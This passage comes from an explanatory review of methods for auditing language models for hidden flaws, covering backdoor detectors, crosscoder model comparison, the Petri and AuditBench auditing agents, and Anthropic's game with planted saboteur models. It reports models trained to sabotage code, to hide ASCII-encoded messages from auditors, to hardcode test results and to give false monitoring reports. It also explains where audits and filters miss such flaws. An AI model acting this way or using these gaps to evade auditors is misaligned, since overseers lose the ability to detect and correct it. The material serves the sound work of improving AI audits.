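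| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four methods that use activations | Attribution to trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt triggers the reply | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag triggers the reply, but training hides the difference in activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those on the quirky models, but the tasks are different. Attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in a quirky model, but only on addition and only when the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Activation-based detectors already did well on addition. The new method is also slower, taking about 12 seconds per response instead of 0.1.

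Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers undisturbed, so it depends on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted examples. This explanation suggests that the method may miss a flaw that runs through a model's ordinary answers, since such a flaw doesn't need to stay separate from them.

### When the trusted data contain the flaw

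A detector can treat a flaw as normal if the flaw is already in the reference data. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference examples have the flaw, and it shifts their activations by the same amount in the same direction. The flawed examples then pull the average towards themselves and increase the variance. However large the shift, the Mahalanobis distance from the reference average to the centre of the flawed examples is less than

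$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

This limit is 4.4 standard deviations with 5 per cent contamination, 2 with 20 per cent and 1 with 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the centre of the normal examples is just as far from the average. If every reference example has the flaw, new examples of it lie at the average and look normal.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured a mild version of this in an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger they were trying to detect, the AUROC of the averaging method fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of the worst-affected variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. So the method tolerates a little contamination, but the researchers did not test more than 5 per cent.

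A flaw in a model's everyday behaviour could contaminate far more of the data. If an auditor collected ordinary answers from the model that flattered its graders as a trusted set, they would include needless advice to see a doctor and recipes with needless chocolate. To leave these out, the auditor would have to suspect they were signs of a problem, which is already a hypothesis. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and that such examples may be hard to obtain.

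### Another model as the baseline

Model comparison replaces the trusted examples with a second model. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken compare the auditor to an editor who receives a new edition of a trusted encyclopedia and checks only the new entries. This saves a lot of work but assumes the old entries are correct.

Besides the political features described earlier, their crosscoder, the joint dictionary they redesigned to reserve space for differences, also found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. This feature was specific to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a comparison with a DeepSeek model. When the researchers suppressed it, GPT-OSS-20B tried to write out song lyrics, mostly inaccurately. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

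Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about this difference, which makes it their best example of an unknown unknown. They had expected to find the political features from earlier research on Chinese models. They also used the labels to filter for "potentially concerning" features before testing any, because most features found in only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Their search through the results was therefore partly targeted, even though they did not have to specify a flaw to run the comparison.

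A joint dictionary can also misrepresent what differs. In a standard crosscoder, each feature $i$ has one direction in model A and another in model B, and researchers judge how exclusive it is to A by the ratio

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2+\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert_2}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and 1 means it belongs only to model A. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

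Part of the reason is how training chooses which features to keep. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a common design that multiplies each feature's activity by the sum of the lengths of its directions in the two models, then keeps the features with the highest results. A feature whose direction has length 1 in both models scores twice as high as an equally active feature whose direction has length 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Training is therefore more likely to drop the feature that marks a difference between the models.

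On artificial data, the redesigned crosscoder found more of the true differences than the original but usually raised more false alarms, including shared concepts that it assigned to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work because later tests can remove false alarms. Even a crosscoder trained on two copies of one model would have sections for exclusive features, so a feature's place in such a section is, by itself, weak evidence of a real difference. To check, Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained a separate translation between the two models and tested whether a feature had the same effect in the other model.

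Researchers must decide in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken found separate features for Chinese government positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong when they reserved 5 per cent, but missed some of these narrower features at 1 or 3 per cent. Results also varied across five runs with different settings or random seeds. The general feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every run, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower features in only two or three.

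### Traces of narrow training

Comparison should be easiest when one model is a retrained version of the other, since their activations largely correspond. Yet the redesigned crosscoder struggled with such pairs in early experiments. A simpler method works remarkably well on some of them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after retraining on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the new training data. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens:

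$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right).$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $n$. When they translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words, the words often described the new training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "culinary", and for one trained on risky financial advice, "stocks". Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text similar to its training data.

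The researchers gave these results to an auditing agent and let it question both models up to five times. The agent identified the general aim of the retraining for 91 per cent of 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even though it could question the models up to 50 times.

Minder and colleagues present this mainly as a warning. The examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Broad training for chat left little or no such trace. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer identified the aim well on average. Models with planted behaviours may therefore make model comparison look more effective than it would be on a commercial model with varied training.

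Averaging also favours changes that occur across all texts. If retraining shifts an activation by 10 units on 1 text in 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the average difference is only 0.01. A constant shift of 1 unit would produce an average difference 100 times larger, even if the rare shift was the dangerous one.

Minder and colleagues compared some of these models with two baselines, the chat model from just before the narrow training and the original model from before any chat training. The difference from the original model also included everything learned from chat training. The agent did about equally well with both baselines, although the traces were weaker with the earlier one. This is good evidence that the choice of baseline doesn't always matter, but the narrow training had left an unusually strong trace in these models.

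### Flaws that both models share

Any comparison misses a flaw that is equally strong in both models. Anthropic suggests that its tool might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It could have done so because the previous version flattered users less. If both versions had flattered users equally, the difference would have been zero, however bad the flattery was.

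Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature in Qwen by comparing Qwen with Llama, and a similar one in the DeepSeek model by comparing that model with GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor who compared Qwen with the DeepSeek model might well have classed the feature as shared and not looked at it further.

Developers often compare a model with earlier versions of itself. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used model comparison to track how behaviours related to recognising tests emerged during training. This baseline can show when something changed, but it can't reveal a flaw that was present from the start and stayed the same.

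An auditor can use several baselines, such as an earlier version, a competitor's model and a model from another country, so that the comparison misses a flaw only if every baseline shares it. If each of five baselines had a 50 per cent chance of having a given flaw, independently of the others, all five would share it only about 3 per cent of the time. The chance is higher for real models, which are less independent because developers use much of the same public text and sometimes train one model on another's output.

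The auditor must also decide how to combine results from different baselines. Reporting only what differs from all of them gives a shorter list, but omits any flaw that even one baseline shares. Reporting whatever differs from at least one avoids this, but each comparison can add thousands of features to read. A difference also doesn't show which model is at fault. GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model tries to fulfil, and either behavior could count as the flaw.

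An auditor who compares a model with several baseline models has to assume only that at least one of them lacks the flaw, which is weaker than assuming that one particular model is sound. Even this weaker assumption is false for flaws common to all current models. Ruff and colleagues mention that people can also write down a concept of normality themselves, as they do in laws. An auditor can use a written standard to flag behaviour that every model shows, but only if the people who wrote it thought to cover that behaviour.

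## How reviewers' expectations decide what is reported as a flaw

Even with a good baseline, the person or auditing agent reading an audit's results starts with expectations about what flaws look like and where to find them.

### Five models and two hours

Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release audit would catch a model that tries to harm the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteur models that sometimes delete data or break code when working on Anthropic's projects. They used two harmless models as controls. All five were derived from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work.

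The audit was behavioural, using the models' conversations and written reasoning but no interpretability tools. An auditing agent called Petri worked from about 700 seed instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each scored for several kinds of misbehaviour. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the study and has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

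| Model | Extra training | Agent's report and average scores | Bowman's probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | Not flagged | Below 50% |
| Harmless | Documents based on Claude's constitution | Not flagged | Below 50% |
| Saboteur | Subtle sabotage of coding and questions | Not flagged | Above 97% |
| Saboteur | Subtle sabotage of coding, and documents describing it | Not flagged | Above 97% |
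| Saboteur | Blatant sabotage of coding | Flagged | Above 97% |

The agent exposed one saboteur on its own, while Bowman classified all five models correctly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one reader and one game. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts, so its output already contained most of what Bowman needed. However, its overall report on the two subtler saboteurs left out the flagged examples, and those two models' average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models.

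A made-up example shows how an average can hide such evidence. Suppose a harmless model's transcripts average 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A saboteur behaves identically except in 20 of 2,000 transcripts, which score 9. Its average is 0.07 higher, or about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance. But a reader who sorts the transcripts by score will find those 20 at the top.

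The choice of baseline also mattered. The production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much lower misbehaviour scores than any of the five models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the harmless models had behaved as well as the production version, the scores alone would have been enough to find every saboteur. But in this game, comparing the five models with the production version would have made the two harmless ones look suspicious too.

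### Choices made before the reading began

Petri's auditing agent starts from seed instructions that someone had to write. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which accompanied the tool's public release, tested 14 leading models with 111 of them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170, including one about flattering a user who is having a manic episode. Anthropic says seeds target the scenarios and behaviours that researchers want to test. The agent improvises a whole conversation from each seed, so it can come across things the seed's writer never imagined, but it starts from a situation that somebody thought worth testing.

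In the five-model audit, the seeds led to enough coding tasks to expose the saboteurs, partly because these models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. A model that sabotaged only genuine internal projects would have been harder to catch.

The scoring dimensions also reflected earlier ideas about what might go wrong. One was called "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic", so someone had anticipated this flaw, but the average score on that dimension did not separate the subtler saboteurs from the harmless models. Bowman found many incriminating transcripts by reading those with high scores for "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior", which does not name a particular flaw.

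A catch-all score is useful because it can pick up behaviour that no other dimension covers, but it depends on what the judge, the language model that assigns the scores, rates as bizarre. A model that deletes test files during a routine repair will probably score high, while one that slightly favours its developer's products in every comparison may score low, although the second flaw could affect far more users.

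Reviewers who read the highest-scoring transcripts also assume that a flaw will be visible in a single conversation. Treutlein and colleagues point out that subtle underperformance might not be. If a model makes 5 per cent more coding mistakes than it needs to, each mistake can look honest, and only the model's average performance on many tasks would reveal the problem. They had not seen their auditing agents investigate such underperformance effectively.

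Bowman's task was to say which models were saboteurs, so he looked for sabotage rather than for anything that might be wrong with each model. One of the harmless models gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. He found no other clear example and kept his probability of sabotage below 50 per cent. This was the right answer in the game, but in a real audit the false report would deserve attention whether or not the model was a saboteur.

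Which parts of a transcript a reader sees can matter as much as what they are looking for. In one case, an employee demanded that a saboteur release another model without authorisation. The saboteur checked the rules and refused, which looks exemplary. But in its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing might earn it more autonomy later.

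How sure readers become also depends on how common they think the flaw is. Three of the five models in this game were saboteurs. If a transcript is 20 times as likely to come from a saboteur as from a harmless model, then by Bayes' rule readers who expect three models in five to be saboteurs should be 97 per cent sure that it came from one. Readers who expect one in 100 should be only 17 per cent sure. Bowman had several examples for each saboteur, so his conclusions would probably hold even if he had expected fewer saboteurs, but a reviewer with that expectation might leave a single ambiguous transcript out of the report.

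### Agents that look where they expect to find something

Having an agent do the reading does not remove the expectations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this when they had agents investigate the model that flattered its graders. Agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of the model's training data.

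The researchers attribute this to the agents' strong expectation that misbehaviour comes from post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Agents with post-training data mainly searched there, while those with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. The expectation was sensible, since post-training did teach the model to exploit the biases, but the documents that explained the behaviour were in the pretraining corpus.

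Such a prior can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose each search of the right corpus has a 20 per cent chance of success. An agent that makes all 20 of its searches there will succeed 99 per cent of the time, but one that makes only two there, because it expects the answer to be elsewhere, will succeed 36 per cent of the time. Extra data can therefore make an audit worse even though the agent is free to ignore it.

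The graders also had expectations. To succeed, an agent had to show that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and a long list of odd behaviours was not enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their grading rubric from an earlier study. They found that it gave too little credit to agents that had shown the model knew this by using its internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to correct the problem. Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them.

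The change is reasonable, because an agent without training data cannot cite any. But it also favours the researchers' own tool, the NLA, and the grader can see which tool an agent used when its report quotes NLA descriptions. Agents with SAEs could also have benefited from the new clause, but SAEs did not reliably help them succeed, which is evidence that the clause does not simply reward any mention of internals.

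### Good evidence and wrong hypotheses

*AuditBench* gives a broader view of how agents use their tools' output. Its 14 planted behaviours include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways. An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates one model at a time and makes up to ten guesses at the end. It succeeds if any guess captures the planted behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

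Access to Petri's findings lowered this to 30.9 per cent. The agent could read summaries of the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour. The standard seeds that produced these transcripts mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resemble. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

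The summaries helped agents find one flaw but made them less likely to find another, because the agents adopted the expectations of whoever wrote the seeds. Agents with the summaries found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they found a model's habit of withholding information that might be used to harm animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them.

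Even accurate evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a relevant clue. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not try the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described its escalating enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery, a more familiar flaw.

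Agents also made poor use of tools that let them choose their own tests. With one such tool, prefilling, the agent supplies the words that the model must begin its answer with. Agents often supplied words the model would probably have used anyway. When another language model wrote varied prompts and opening words for them, their success rate rose from about 35 to 51.6 per cent. The agents' choice of tests was clearly part of the problem, though this version of the tool also helped by returning 20 or 100 answers at a time.

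Other expectations were built into the instructions and the software. The researchers told the agent that a planted behaviour definitely existed, and gave it a list of things that were "definitely not the quirk", including refusals, garbled text and formatting artefacts. The list keeps the agent from spending time on oddities that don't matter, but one of the planted behaviours is to hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data by encoding them as ASCII characters. An agent that found such a message could easily dismiss it as garbled text.

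The SAE output went through two filters before the agent saw it. In one, a language model removed features for syntax, general assistant behaviour and attempts to manipulate a model, and was told to exclude a feature when in doubt. In the other, it scored how well the active features at each position formed a specific theme, and was told to give low scores to themes about the assistant's communication style or AI systems themselves. These instructions make sense if the flaw is a secret loyalty to a country, but much less sense if it is flattery, which is a style of communication, or an objective concerning reward models, which are AI systems.

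*AuditBench* reports that the filters were necessary because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent. That is probably true, and people would struggle with the raw output even more. But using filters meant that someone had judged what was relevant before the supposedly open-ended reading began. The agent might also do better with a stronger language model, since it often had difficulty interpreting evidence it already had.

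### True differences that count as a miss

It can be hard to tell whether a reader has failed. Researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that compare two models by sending both the same prompts and reading the answers. They told each agent to presume the models were identical until it had good evidence otherwise, and warned it about confirmation bias. Each agent had ten turns and could report that it had found no difference.

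In most respects these agents worked well. They rarely reported differences between two copies of the same model. They often identified behaviours that the researchers had introduced through hidden instructions, such as answering short prompts in French, but were worse at working out what triggered those behaviours. They also helped find differences that a reader would not consider odd. In one test, a model changed the indentation of its Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that saw only this model reported that the model kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby". An agent that could compare it with the original model noticed the change in indentation but missed the connection with animals.

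The researchers then tried a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman, the same planted flaw that both methods in Kempf and colleagues' comparison had missed. The agents also noticed its shorter answers, and reported that it used less formatting and no longer pointed out that it was an AI before responding in safety-critical situations. Several of these differences held up when the researchers checked them, but none was the planted assumption about gender.

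Google DeepMind's researchers blame the planted-behaviour model. Training had changed the model much more than they intended, and some of the side effects were easier to notice than the assumption about users' gender. On this view, the agents did their job by finding real differences, and the mistake was to treat the planted behaviour as the only right answer. The missing AI disclaimers might matter more to users than that assumption.

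The researchers tested only one such model, and their explanation doesn't fully excuse the agents. Each run was supposed to end once an agent had found and confirmed one difference, so obvious differences can crowd out subtler ones however many runs there are. If a run had a 1 per cent chance of ending with the gender assumption, all 50 runs would miss it about 61 per cent of the time. Ordinary retraining can also change many things at once, so a real audit with this rule could miss a serious flaw because the agents stopped after finding that the model's answers had become shorter.

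Whether the agents or the test failed depends on what the test was for. The test was an unfair measure of whether the agents report true differences, but the miss still counts against them if a developer needs to rely on them to find a particular hidden flaw. An auditor could reduce the problem by giving the agents in later runs a list of the differences already found and telling them to look for others.

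The agents also had to decide which differences to report. Their instructions asked for "novel or surprising" ones that would be valuable to an AI researcher. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose the three most interesting findings for each pair of models from nearly 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it chose a difference in how they prefer to compute Fibonacci numbers, a difference in how they use emojis, and the older model's habit of adding suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons. A safety reviewer would probably have put the helplines first and might have replaced the other two with findings that were not chosen.

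### Blind readers, control models and written expectations

The simplest remedy is to use several readers who don't know the answer and can't influence one another. The original auditing game did this with four teams, whose different routes showed how much depended on access to the training data. But human teams are hard to assemble and can't play again once they know the answer. Agents can start afresh any number of times, so *AuditBench* could run its agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

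Repetition helps less when all the readers think alike. In one of the benchmark's models, a planted scepticism about AI regulation appears only when the user discusses specific legislation. The agent that could only chat with the model found it in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, four runs would find it at least once only about 23 per cent of the time. Giving the agent an activation oracle raised its success to 14 of 16. So an auditor who can use several readers should probably give them different tools and starting points.

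Blinding an agent also takes care, because it may have learned about the test from its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor partly because it did not know the paper about the model it would investigate, so it could not recognise the answer. This kind of blinding removes knowledge of a particular answer but not broader expectations, such as the auditor's general belief that misbehaviour comes from post-training, which had caused the trouble with the full training data.

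Control models with nothing planted in them can show when reviewers' expectations cause false alarms. Before the five-model audit, Treutlein and colleagues used a language model to grade how often each model committed sabotage. When they asked the grader to look for any flaw that might indicate subtle sabotage, it found such flaws in the harmless models too. It found nothing in those models when asked to look for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain. Without the harmless models, the researchers could have accepted every subtle sign in the saboteurs' answers as real sabotage.

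Bowman cleared both harmless models, but two controls are weak evidence of a low false-accusation rate, because a reader who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, and the agent can make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the agent's success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model.

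A control should also contain ordinary oddities. Redwood Research found that innocent bugs and strange design choices made both human and AI auditors too suspicious of honest research code. Two identical models are an easy control because there are no differences to find. A harder and more realistic control is a model given similar training without the harmful part, like the harmless model trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Such a control for the Gemma model could have separated the differences caused by the planted assumption about gender from those caused by retraining in general.

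Auditors can also write down what they expect before they look, including which findings would count as flaws and how many examples they would need. The evidence for this remedy is less direct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues froze their revised rubric before applying it to all the runs, so they could not change the standard for a report they liked. But freezing it did not undo the choices they had already made when adjusting the rubric to their own judgement.

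A record of this kind can also show which results deserve less weight. *AuditBench* names 12 models that were used to develop its tools. The cut-off for one of the SAE filters was chosen by trying different values on those models. One of the 12 is the model with the planted scepticism about AI regulation, on which access to an SAE raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. That result is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than the same improvement on a model not used in development would be, and readers can tell only because the paper lists the models.

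An auditor can write down expectations beforehand and still keep the audit open-ended. For example, an auditor comparing two models might note in advance that missing AI disclaimers would be a flaw and that a different way of computing Fibonacci numbers would not. If the comparison turns up something not on the list, the auditor can still report it and note that they judged its seriousness afterwards.
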